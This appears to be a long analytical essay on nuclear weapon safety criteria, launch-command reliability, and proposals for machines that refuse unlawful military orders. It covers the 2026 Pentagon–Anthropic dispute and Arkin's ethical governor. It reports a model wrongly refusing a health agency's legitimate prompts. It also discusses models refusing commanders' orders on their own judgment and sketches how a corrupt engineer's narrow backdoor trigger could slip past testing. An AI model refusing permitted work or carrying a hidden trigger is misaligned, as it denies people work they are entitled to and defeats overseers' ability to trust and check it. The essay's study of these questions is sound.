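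The calculation depends on the barriers being independent. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first has already failed. If a fire that defeats the first barrier also defeats the second one time in ten, the result is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than the limit. Goldsboro was an extreme case, since one event got past three mechanisms. Cooper calls the simple multiplication "not defensible" unless the subsystems are independent, and Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

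Engineers infer the "one in a million" figure from known properties of materials, tests of individual parts, computer models and a judgment that the barriers do not share a weakness. Nobody has observed it as a frequency. The argument is persuasive mainly because accidents are physical events, and a metal melts at the same temperature whatever caused the fire.

The stockpile was slow to meet these limits. Nearly every weapon in the 1970s stockpile needed changes to adopt the new design fully, but both the Department of Defense and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for refits. Most of the improvement came as new models replaced old ones. In 1990, more than two decades after Walske's letter, only half the weapons in the stockpile had the new safety features.

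### What the limits leave out

The Walske criteria apply only to nuclear detonations, so an accident like the one near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 would not violate them. The conventional explosive in two of the bombs that fell there went off and scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Stevens set up a group to consider an acceptable probability for scattering plutonium, but it concluded that any acceptable figure would be too strict for designers to work within.

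The criteria also leave out deliberate misuse. The 1968 letter limits detonations "due to warhead component malfunctions" when no one has sent the weapon an arming signal, so it does not cover a saboteur who sends the right signals. Stevens's group tried to include deliberate unauthorized acts in its work on acceptable risk. He recalls that this proved "especially troublesome" and led the group to stop work.

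He does not explain the difficulty, but one likely reason is that a saboteur can study the design, choose the easiest route and defeat two barriers in a planned order. Where lightning strikes a weapon does not depend on which part is weakest. The multiplication is not valid for sabotage because the failures are no longer independent accidents.

The unique signal does not have to be secret, whereas publishing the code for a permissive action link would defeat the lock. Cooper's report, which Sandia released to the public, prints the signal patterns for two types of stronglink, and this does not make a burning plane any more likely to reproduce them.

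Protection against deliberate misuse depends on those codes, devices that disable a weapon when someone tampers with it, guards, and vetted military personnel. The Department of Defense describes these in the same chapter as the accident limits, but it gives no probability for misuse, and no comparable figure is public. The odds of guessing a random code are easy to calculate, but the chance that an insider reveals the code or a thief bypasses the lock is much harder to estimate.

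Accident safety and protection against misuse can share hardware. The first coded locks used a modified version of a switch that engineers had developed to prevent accidents. But the two goals can also conflict. In a 1967 letter, Jack Howard, a senior Sandia manager, warned the physicist Edward Teller that the wiring for a coded lock could increase the danger from lightning because it carried power into the warhead.

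Once the enabling signals arrive, the main limits no longer apply. For a missile warhead that has been launched but has not yet received its final arming signal, the 1968 letter sets a general limit of one in 10,000. This limit is a hundred times looser than the accident limit and covers only a warhead that explodes too early. After the final arming signal, the weapon is required to work. A stronglink closes when it receives the correct pattern, whether the order behind it was lawful, unlawful or forged.

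### The cost to "always"

Every safety device is one more part that can fail when the weapon is supposed to work. When Sandia's engineers wanted to add sensing switches to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. If a firing signal has to pass through three switches that each work 99 percent of the time, it gets through only about 97 percent of the time.

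Experience supported the fear of duds. Howard's letter mentions recent evidence that mechanical safety devices had made weapons less reliable. In the mid-1960s, a safety mechanism in the W47, a warhead for submarine missiles, caused so many problems that the Navy eventually had to replace all the warheads. Howard described the goal as a weapon that its users could quickly convert from "perfectly safe" to "perfectly reliable".

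The newer designs ease this conflict because the safety and reliability requirements apply under different conditions. A weapon that has been through a fire does not have to work, so a weaklink can permanently disable it without compromising "always". The conflict remains for weapons in good condition. If faulty equipment sends a stronglink the wrong signal during a real launch, the weapon becomes a dud, as it would after too many wrong tries at a coded lock.

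"Always" also depends on crews receiving orders and carrying them out. US Strategic Command tries to measure this. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a June 2020 instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a research organization, obtained through a freedom of information request. The instruction defines the reliability of command and control procedures as the chance that a crew gets a valid launch message and then completes every step needed to fire the weapon. The measurement covers the process from sending the message to releasing the weapon, including decoding, authentication and any coded locks. Where feasible, test flights begin with a practice message. Twice a year, the Air Force also rehearses Minuteman launches up to and including turning the keys.

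The military removed the reliability values before releasing the document. The only public thresholds Hayes reports are for radio links, including the one between missile launch sites and the aircraft that can launch the missiles if the underground centers are destroyed. A connection rate of 99 percent is graded green, and anything below 96 percent is red. An order can travel by several routes, so a link's grade does not measure the chance that a launch would fail. Still, a safety barrier that failed as often as a green link, once in 100 attempts, would fall far short of Sandia's target.

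Strategic Command reports the crews' reliability separately from the weapon's and does not combine the two. Hayes uses invented numbers to show the effect of combining them. If a missile works 90 percent of the time and there is an 85 percent chance that the crew receives the order and acts on it, the chance that both happen is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 percent. Multiplication weakens "always" because every step has to succeed, but it strengthens "never" because a single barrier that holds can prevent a detonation.

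Hayes argues that figures from peacetime tests may give commanders false confidence. He cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, who pointed out that connections would come and go during a nuclear war as attacks destroyed ground stations, explosions disrupted radio signals and generators ran out of fuel. Any single probability would rest on so many assumptions that it would mean very little. This is a strong objection to using the figures as wartime forecasts, though they can still help identify a faulty radio or a poorly trained crew. Hayes also suggests that the figures might make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons, but this is speculative.

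The definition also affects what counts as a failure. A message is "valid" if it is authentic and properly formed, whatever it orders. A crew that received a valid message but refused to launch because it believed the strike was illegal would lower the reliability figure just as a broken radio would.

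## The case for leaving lawfulness to people

Two generals said in 2017 that they would refuse an illegal nuclear order, although Strategic Command would count a refusal to launch as a failure in its statistics. Robert Kehler, a retired head of the command, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the military does not follow orders blindly. He said that if he had doubted an order was legal, he would have raised a question and said he was not ready to proceed. Four days later John Hyten, who led the command at the time, told a security conference in Halifax, Canada, that he would say "Mr. President, that's illegal". He expected the president to ask what would be legal, and the command to offer other options. He added that an officer who carries out an unlawful order could go to prison for life.

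Both generals assumed that a person would make the judgment and answer for it. People who want to keep it that way argue that the law places its duties on people, and that commanders need equipment that works when they order it to. They also warn that if a machine could refuse orders, whoever trained, updated or corrupted it would have a veto.

### Duties that fall on persons

The treaty duty to take precautions binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A court can try a commander who orders a massacre or a pilot who knowingly bombs a hospital, which gives both a reason to check beforehand that an attack is lawful. If a model, which no court can try, cleared a strike that turned out to be a crime, the commander could plead that he had relied on it, and its engineers could reply that they had never chosen a target.

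Some scholars go further and hold that nobody may hand this judgment to a machine, however accurate it is. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the law of war, like a criminal trial, requires a human being to interpret the rules and weigh the case, so the authority to start using lethal force cannot pass to an automated process. The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reached a similar conclusion from administrative law in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016). Under that law, officials who hold power over people must consider each case and may not commit themselves to a decision in advance. Lieblich and Benvenisti argued that using a weapon that acts on instructions written before the battle breaks this rule, and that enemies too are owed a real decision.

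These arguments were made against machines that decide to kill. A machine that judges legality and can only refuse orders would never start an attack, so a person would still make any decision to kill. The objection regains some force if commanders treat the machine's "comply" as legal clearance. A commander who expects the machine to catch unlawful orders may examine orders less closely, just as a second launch officer may accept the first officer's reading of a code.

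US policy on conventional weapons also assigns the judgment to people. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last reissued in January 2023, requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it does not ban such weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that operators do not have to be in constant control.

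It is unclear whether a weapon that refuses orders would satisfy the directive. A commander whose weapon rejected a lawful order could fairly complain that it had overridden his judgment over the use of force. But the directive requires only "appropriate" judgment, so a department that wanted such a weapon could call the veto a safeguard.

The rules may change soon. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, but the review was still under way in late July, according to Just Security. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the draft would also require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility"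 over the use of force.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The fear of a supplier's veto became the subject of a national dispute in 2026. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its public ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

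According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in fall 2025 to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance.

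On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or might use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The formal designation followed on March 3.

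The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports in the court record identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

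Anthropic wanted to rule out two kinds of use even where the law allowed them, so neither restriction was a test of legality. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit, with its own officials deciding what the law allowed. The restrictions existed only in the contract, with no software to enforce them, and Anthropic could not see how the military used the model.

The Pentagon's concern still applies to a machine that refuses orders, because a company could train its preferences into the model instead of writing them into a contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues on operational grounds that the Pentagon should not have to accept the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

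A model can block legitimate work without anyone intending it, as a small incident in 2025 showed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody accused the company of malice. Unlike a public health agency, a commander under attack may not be able to wait for a fix.

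### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation challenged there. Its judges did not want to manage how the military obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

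The final rulings also favored different sides. Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and a divided appeals panel ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the panel's opinion at length.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
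| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive required | Yes, because the law targets covert sabotage | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The government's technical argument changed during the California case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter the next version before delivering it. Lin replied that many suppliers of military software could do the same. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any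 other "black box" model, and Lin found no reason to expect sabotage from a company that had stated its objections openly.

The appeals court found enough risk in the next version of Claude. The majority held that, under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk includes the risk that anyone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law applies to its conduct regardless of motive.

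Both rulings can be right on the wording of the two laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, because Lin concluded that the government would not have taken these measures without Anthropic's public criticism.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting from the appeals ruling, read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning matters to anyone who might build a legality judge. If the Pentagon commissioned one, refusals would be part of the product's function. But a supplier that added refusals against the Pentagon's wishes could fall within the majority's definition, even if it announced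 them and every order it blocked was a crime.

The appeals ruling may be overturned. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

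### "Minimal refusal rates"

On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI signed an agreement for its models to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit suggest that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refuses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models built for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The document does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

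OpenAI says it rejected this language and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to a version with the same number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. In the February 27 agreement, the text under the same heading is entirely blacked out. The documents are therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but only weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to it.

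The request makes sense if most refusals are false ones, like those at the disease control agency. But a refusal rate also counts correct refusals. Suppose a model receives 1,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. A perfect judge would refuse 1 percent of the orders. If the contract allowed a rate of only 0.1 percent, the model could refuse just one order and would have to carry out at least nine unlawful ones. To avoid this, a contract would need separate limits for false refusal and wrongful compliance, like the engineers' separate requirements for "always" and "never".

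The Pentagon apparently objected less to a supplier's technical control than to a supplier's claim that it could veto lawful uses. OpenAI says that under its Pentagon deal, its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that it controls and its own security-cleared staff "in the loop". If so, OpenAI would be better able to interfere in practice than Anthropic, which could neither see the military's prompts nor change an installed model. The Intercept reports that OpenAI's agreement nevertheless allows any use the government considers legal.

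Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objected in comments to The Intercept that companies are making decisions about warfare that the state is obliged to make, including what limits to place on a military's use of AI. Her concern applies both to companies that remove safeguards and to those that insist on them.

### Custody of a code and custody of a model

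Nuclear codes also require trust in the people who make and guard them, but checking a code is simple because it has one correct value. If someone alters the code on the president's card or in a crew's safe, the next comparison fails. Secretly copying a code leaves no such evidence, but officials can replace the code. The company that builds a coded lock has no influence over which orders the lock will accept.

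Training spreads a model's disposition, its tendency to respond a certain way to a certain kind of situation, across billions of numbers, so there is no single value to compare. Engineers cannot reliably read the disposition from those numbers, so they learn about it mostly by testing the model.

Engineers can solve part of the problem by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of an approved model, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. Checking the fingerprint before each use would detect later tampering about as reliably as comparing two codes. But a match shows only that the model is the one the military approved. The fingerprint would still match if someone had corrupted the model during training, and each new version has a new fingerprint.

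Testing has to cover that gap. According to the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real use, and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. This would probably catch a model that had become generally unreliable. A narrow change is harder to find. Suppose a corrupt engineer trains a legality judge to refuse any strike on one country's radar stations and leaves everything else alone. If one scenario in 10,000 involves such a station, the chance that 1,000 random tests include at least one is

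1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 percent. An engineer who knows the test questions can choose a trigger that none of them contains.

A commander would also struggle to interpret a model's refusal on legal grounds. A code mismatch means that something is wrong with the message or the card, but a refusal may mean that the order is unlawful, that the model is mistaken, or that an enemy has tampered with the model. A written explanation would help only if the commander had time to check it, and a corrupted model could write a plausible one.

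People have hidden dispositions too, and officers can be bribed, blackmailed or mistaken. But corrupting one officer compromises only one post. If the same model ran in every command center and weapon, one successful change to it would affect them all. Adding copies of that model would not provide the independence that the engineers' multiplication requires.

The government could avoid a company's veto by training its own model to judge whether orders are lawful. But then the officials whose orders the model was supposed to check would control its training and could ask for minimal refusal rates. An administration can also replace officers who refuse, as the Air Force removed Hering for asking a question. But a dismissal is public, or the officer can make it public, whereas a retrained model could look the same to everyone who used it.

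### How well people can judge an order

The arguments against letting a machine judge whether an order is lawful are stronger than the evidence that people judge it well. When a senator asked Kehler what would happen if he told the president he was not ready to proceed, he said he did not know exactly. A refusal by Hyten might not have stopped a launch either, unless the president had consulted him before the order went to the crews.

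Further down the chain of command, the law encourages obedience. The *Manual for Courts-Martial*, the rulebook for American military trials, also contains the presumption of lawfulness that counted against Kisala, the service member who refused the anthrax vaccine. The presumption does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. If a soldier is tried for refusing an order, the military judge decides whether the order was lawful. A lawful order is binding even if the soldier honestly believed it was unlawful.

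Armies have good reason for this rule, since a unit could not function if every order had to be proved lawful first. But it means that soldiers are expected to obey when in doubt, and a crew can rarely tell when a strike's expected civilian harm is excessive. So "leaving lawfulness to people" mostly means leaving it to the few commanders and lawyers who see the intelligence, and trusting everyone else to refuse only the most obviously criminal orders.

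Even commanders may not have the facts when they matter. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Nobody has judged this new situation, and it is unclear whether the commander's approval of the original attack still covers a search for individual tanks, or who would be responsible if an attack then broke the law.

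Software makes this problem worse because, in conventional war, it can now suggest targets and plan attacks faster than people can examine them. A military lawyer who reviews ten strikes in an eight-hour shift has 48 minutes for each. If planning software raises the number to 100 and nobody hires more lawyers, the lawyer has less than five minutes for each. The lawyer's approval would still appear in the record, but it would be a much weaker check on whether the strike was lawful.

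The best recent evidence on the troops themselves is a June 2025 poll of 818 active-duty service members by the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Eighty percent understood that they have a duty to disobey orders that violate the Constitution, human rights or humanitarian law (UMass Amherst, 2025). Nine percent said they would obey any order, another 9 percent did not know, and 2 percent had no comment. The lab also asked them to describe in their own words when they would disobey. About a quarter gave the example of an order to harm civilians, which was the most common answer.

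For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 80 percent would be about three points. The larger uncertainty is how well the answers predict behavior. Refusing an imaginary order in a questionnaire carries no risk of prison, and someone who knows the duty may still fail to recognize an unlawful order. The lab's researchers, writing in Minnesota Lawyer (2025), acknowledge that troops are not trained in legal nuances and are conditioned to obey. Senator Elissa Slotkin also said that serving troops had come to her worried about personal liability over operations such as the 2025 boat strikes in the Caribbean, according to Asia Times (2025).

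Support for leaving the nuclear decision to one person also seems to depend on events. The lab found that the share of Americans with military training who favored the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons fell by 10 percentage points during a bombing campaign against Iran, as UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports.

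The poll does suggest that willingness to refuse is not the main weakness. Suppose, generously, that each Minuteman launch officer would refuse an order he knew to be illegal 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys, so a crew would vote to launch with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The chance that at least two of the five crews voted to launch would be

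1 − 0.96^5 − 5 × 0.04 × 0.96^4 ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 percent. In practice the officers would probably launch, because nothing in the message would tell them that the order was illegal.

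## The case for a machine that judges lawfulness

A launch crew cannot judge whether an order is lawful if it arrives without the facts behind it. A machine with access to the military's intelligence could examine both, and Grimal and Pollard think commanders may one day have a legal duty to use one. The law already requires commanders to take every feasible precaution before an attack. They argue that if a machine could catch unlawful orders, using it would be a feasible precaution, and commanders would have to respect its refusals. This holds only if the machine judges orders well, because the law could hardly require a commander to rely on bad advice.

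Grimal and Pollard compare their machine to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when a pilot's mistake is about to make the wings lose lift. They acknowledge in a footnote that a faulty anti-stall system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019.

### Four stages

The two lawyers first had to decide how strict the machine should be. American soldiers may refuse only clearly unlawful orders, while a German court has asked soldiers for a "thinking" obedience that also takes account of conscience. Grimal and Pollard find the American standard too weak for a machine that could check much more. They find the German one too vague, because a programmer could not turn human dignity into a quantity. Their machine would apply the whole law of war and the military's own rules, and "operate as though it was a military lawyer". It would put each order through four stages:

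1. Authentication: the machine checks that the order is genuine.
2. The core law of war: separate programs test distinction, proportionality and precautions, and repeat the tests as the situation changes.
3. Wider rules: the machine compares the order with other treaties, customary law, military manuals and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own instructions on when it may fire. It also looks for motives such as revenge.
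4. Response: the machine lets the order proceed or refuses it.

An order that fails any test goes straight to refusal, which can take three forms. In a passive refusal, the machine reports its findings to the person who gave the order and allows a similar order. An active refusal rejects the order at once but still allows similar ones. A preventative refusal also blocks similar orders in the future. Grimal and Pollard describe passive refusal as closer to a warning, but they do not draw a sharp line between it and active refusal.

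### One strike order

Suppose a colonel orders a drone crew to drop a 500-pound bomb at 2 p.m. on a rocket launcher in a warehouse yard at the edge of a town. Four civilians are working in the yard, and twelve more are at home in the apartment building next door. The machine would need the following information:

| Test | Information needed | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Who sent the order, and whether a colonel may order this strike | Codes on the military network; a list of commanders and their powers |
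| Distinction | Whether the object is a launcher, and whether it is still there | Drone video, satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications |
| Proportionality | How many civilians the bomb would probably kill, and what destroying the launcher would achieve | Video of the buildings, population records, weapon test data, the commander's plan |
| Precautions | Whether another weapon or time would cause less harm | The drone's weapons list; records of daily movements in the area |
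| Wider rules | Whether another rule forbids the strike or reserves it for a higher officer | Treaty texts, manuals, rules of engagement, lists of protected sites |

The US military's Maven targeting software already combines some of this information. In the 2026 war with Iran, it used radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

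The colonel's code is valid and a colonel may order this kind of strike, so the order passes the first stage. The video and the radar signals both indicate a launcher, so it passes the distinction test. For proportionality, the machine estimates that the bomb would kill each worker with probability 0.5 and each resident with probability 0.25. The expected number of civilian deaths is

4 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.25 = 5.

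Suppose the machine accepts this as proportionate. The order still fails the precautions test, because the drone also carries a small missile that would destroy the launcher just as reliably. The missile would spare the apartment building and kill each worker with probability 0.25, which gives

4 × 0.25 = 1

expected death instead of five. The machine actively refuses the order, and the colonel orders the missile instead.

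The new order passes the second stage but fails the third, because the rules of engagement require a general's approval for any strike likely to kill a civilian. The machine enforces policy as well as law, so this refusal does not mean the strike is illegal. The general approves the strike, and the machine lets the order proceed but keeps repeating its tests. Just before two o'clock, a bus with 20 children stops at the gate. If each child has a one-in-four chance of dying, the expected deaths rise from one to six, and the machine stops the attack. A commander would have the same duty to cancel but might not be watching the gate.

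The machine gets this right because its information is correct. Grimal and Pollard call the second-stage tests independent, but all of them would rely on the same information about the yard. If the launcher were really a drilling truck, the distinction test would still approve it as a target, and the proportionality test would count a military advantage that did not exist. In the Iran war, a strike hit a school in Minab. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* calls an attack on such a school a clear violation of distinction if there was no military target inside. A legality machine could have stopped that strike only if its data identified the building as a school.

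### What counts as "excessive"

The example skipped the hardest step, deciding that five expected deaths were not excessive. Grimal and Pollard name this test, proportionality, without explaining how to compute it. They write that people and objects "can ultimately be assigned values", and that a machine could not assess proportionality otherwise, but they do not propose any values.

Suppose a designer scores the advantage of destroying the launcher at 10 points. If the designer allows 0.6 expected deaths per point, the limit is six deaths and the machine approves the bomb. At 0.4 deaths per point, the limit is four and the machine rejects the same bomb. The result depends on the number of deaths allowed per point, which the treaty does not specify.

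The flowchart that summarizes the scheme also gets the test wrong, probably through a drafting slip. In the flowchart, the machine refuses an order if "the value of the target" is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The legal test forbids an attack if the civilian harm is excessive compared with that advantage. Even if a programmer replaced the target's value with civilian harm, the machine would still block attacks that pass the legal test and allow those that fail it.

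Researchers who test language models have the same difficulty with proportionality. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) treats any choice of a purely civilian target as an apparent violation. It also records how often a model chooses targets that both civilians and the military use, such as some infrastructure, but does not count those choices as illegal.

KTVZ, a regional news site, reports that some experts think a machine should never decide how much civilian harm is acceptable. One reply is that commanders already make this tradeoff without stating a number, and that lawyers could inspect and dispute a written one. But a fixed number would also apply in situations its designer never considered.

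### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already explicitly built this trade into a system. In 2006, according to HistoryNet, the Army Research Office gave him $290,000 over three years to develop an ethical framework for battlefield robots. He submitted his final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, in September 2009.

Arkin's team at Georgia Tech called its software an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sat between a robot's control software and its weapons, and judged attacks that the control software proposed, not orders from a commander. It turned sensor data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark" and compared them with a list of prohibitions. It blocked any attack that violated a prohibition or that the rules of engagement did not require. If an attack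 passed both checks, the governor searched for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least civilian harm.

The team handled "excessive" with a lookup table. It ranked the military importance of each target from 1 to 5. Rank 1 justified no civilian harm, rank 2 a low level, ranks 3 and 4 a medium level, and rank 5 a high level. The team described these values as purely hypothetical. The table makes the test computable, but somebody still has to rank the target and decide what "low" means.

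In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though it might have killed the people in the taxi.

The design also partly addressed the worry about who controls the machine. It stored the laws of war separately from the rules for a single mission, and changing those laws required two keys. This applies the idea behind the nuclear two-person rule to changes in the stored laws.

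The governor depended on the robot identifying its targets accurately, which Arkin's team assumed it could do. Georgia Tech's *Military Robots for the 'War After Next'* (2009) reports Arkin's admission that no technology could yet tell combatants from noncombatants, though he saw no fundamental obstacle. By 2014 he still found no military using robots to reduce ethical violations, and his work on ethical software had turned to health care for people with Parkinson's disease. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) extended the idea to eldercare robots and robot nannies.

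### A nuclear launch

In Grimal and Pollard's most extreme scenario, two nuclear powers are already at war and one president orders a nuclear attack. The order reaches a submarine commander and a general who oversees at least two other launch sites, and then all communications fail. Grimal and Pollard compare the scenario to the 1995 film *Crimson Tide*, in which two submarine officers disagree about whether to launch after receiving a second message they cannot read.

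A machine on the submarine would authenticate the order and then look for a legitimate military target. If it found none, or found evidence that the target was the civilian population, it could refuse. It would also refuse if another weapon would achieve a similar result, at least until more information arrived.

The scheme is weakest on proportionality. Grimal and Pollard suggest that the machine might have to treat this test as passed if the strategic level had authorized the launch and all the expected civilian harm. The machine would then be checking authorization again instead of judging whether the harm was excessive, and it would pass any order the president gave knowing the consequences.

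They also recommend only passive refusal for nuclear weapons. They doubt that states would install anything stronger, and they want strategic decisions to remain with humans. The machine would offer "a word of caution, as opposed to an absolute rebuttal". But a passive refusal is supposed to inform the person who gave the order, and in this scenario the submarine cannot reach the president, so the warning would go to a commander who has no way to check it.

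For this reason Grimal and Pollard prefer to put the machine as high in the chain of command as possible, perhaps in the satchel that accompanies the president. There it could stop a bad order before several launch sites received it. They add that the satchel could contain a pre-programmed "correct strategic response" to speed up decisions. The machine would then advise on whether and how to strike, a much larger role than checking legality.

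One paper says in a footnote that it is "at least conceivable" that an AI could replace one of the two people who verify a launch order at each step. Adding an AI to the two people would add a check, but replacing one of them would remove a human check. If the AI wrongly approved an order, only one person at that step would be left to notice.

Wrong refusals could also spread. Suppose the same software held one of the two keys in each of the five Minuteman crews and wrongly refused one lawful order in 1,000. Two crews are enough to launch, so the refusals would block a launch only if at least four crews failed together. If the failures were independent, the chance would be about

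5 × 0.001^4 = 5/1,000,000,000,000,

or five in a trillion. But copies of one program are not independent, and if they all made the same mistake, the chance would be close to one in 1,000.

### Fear of punishment and law-following AI

Grimal and Pollard first argue that a machine could refuse an order without fear for its job, its life or its family. A soldier who doubts an order risks a court-martial, and may also fear a reputation for cowardice or feel loyal to the unit. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, similarly expects military AI to be neutral about risk, with neither a soldier's fear of death nor the recklessness of some elite units.

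Fear of punishment also prevents crimes, however. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that officials hesitate to break the law partly because a court may punish them personally. An AI has no such reason to hesitate. An AI designed only to be loyal would break the law whenever that served its user and the risk of getting caught was low enough. O'Keefe and colleagues call such systems "AI henchmen". A would-be dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. Replacing them with AI henchmen would remove that obstacle.

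In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose designing AI agents, meaning systems that carry out computer tasks as well as a human expert, to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. The law would place duties on the agents directly without giving them rights. Anyone who wanted to use one in government would first have to show that it follows the law.

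Arkin's team had to translate each rule into a logical formula. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because current models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. Future agents could also look up new court decisions and consult lawyers in hard cases. This removes one obstacle to Grimal and Pollard's third stage, where the machine must apply a large body of treaties and manuals. It helps less with the second stage, because the machine cannot learn from a treaty who is in the apartment building.

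O'Keefe and colleagues do not insist that an agent obey every law, and they would consider letting it take some legal risk. Their proposal therefore does not settle whether a model should comply with an order to strike when it estimates a 20 percent chance that the strike is unlawful.

### Speed and the legal review of targets

The second advantage is speed. Grimal and Pollard observe that a submarine commander cannot analyze a long set of legal instructions as a New York attorney would, let alone as fast as a supercomputer.

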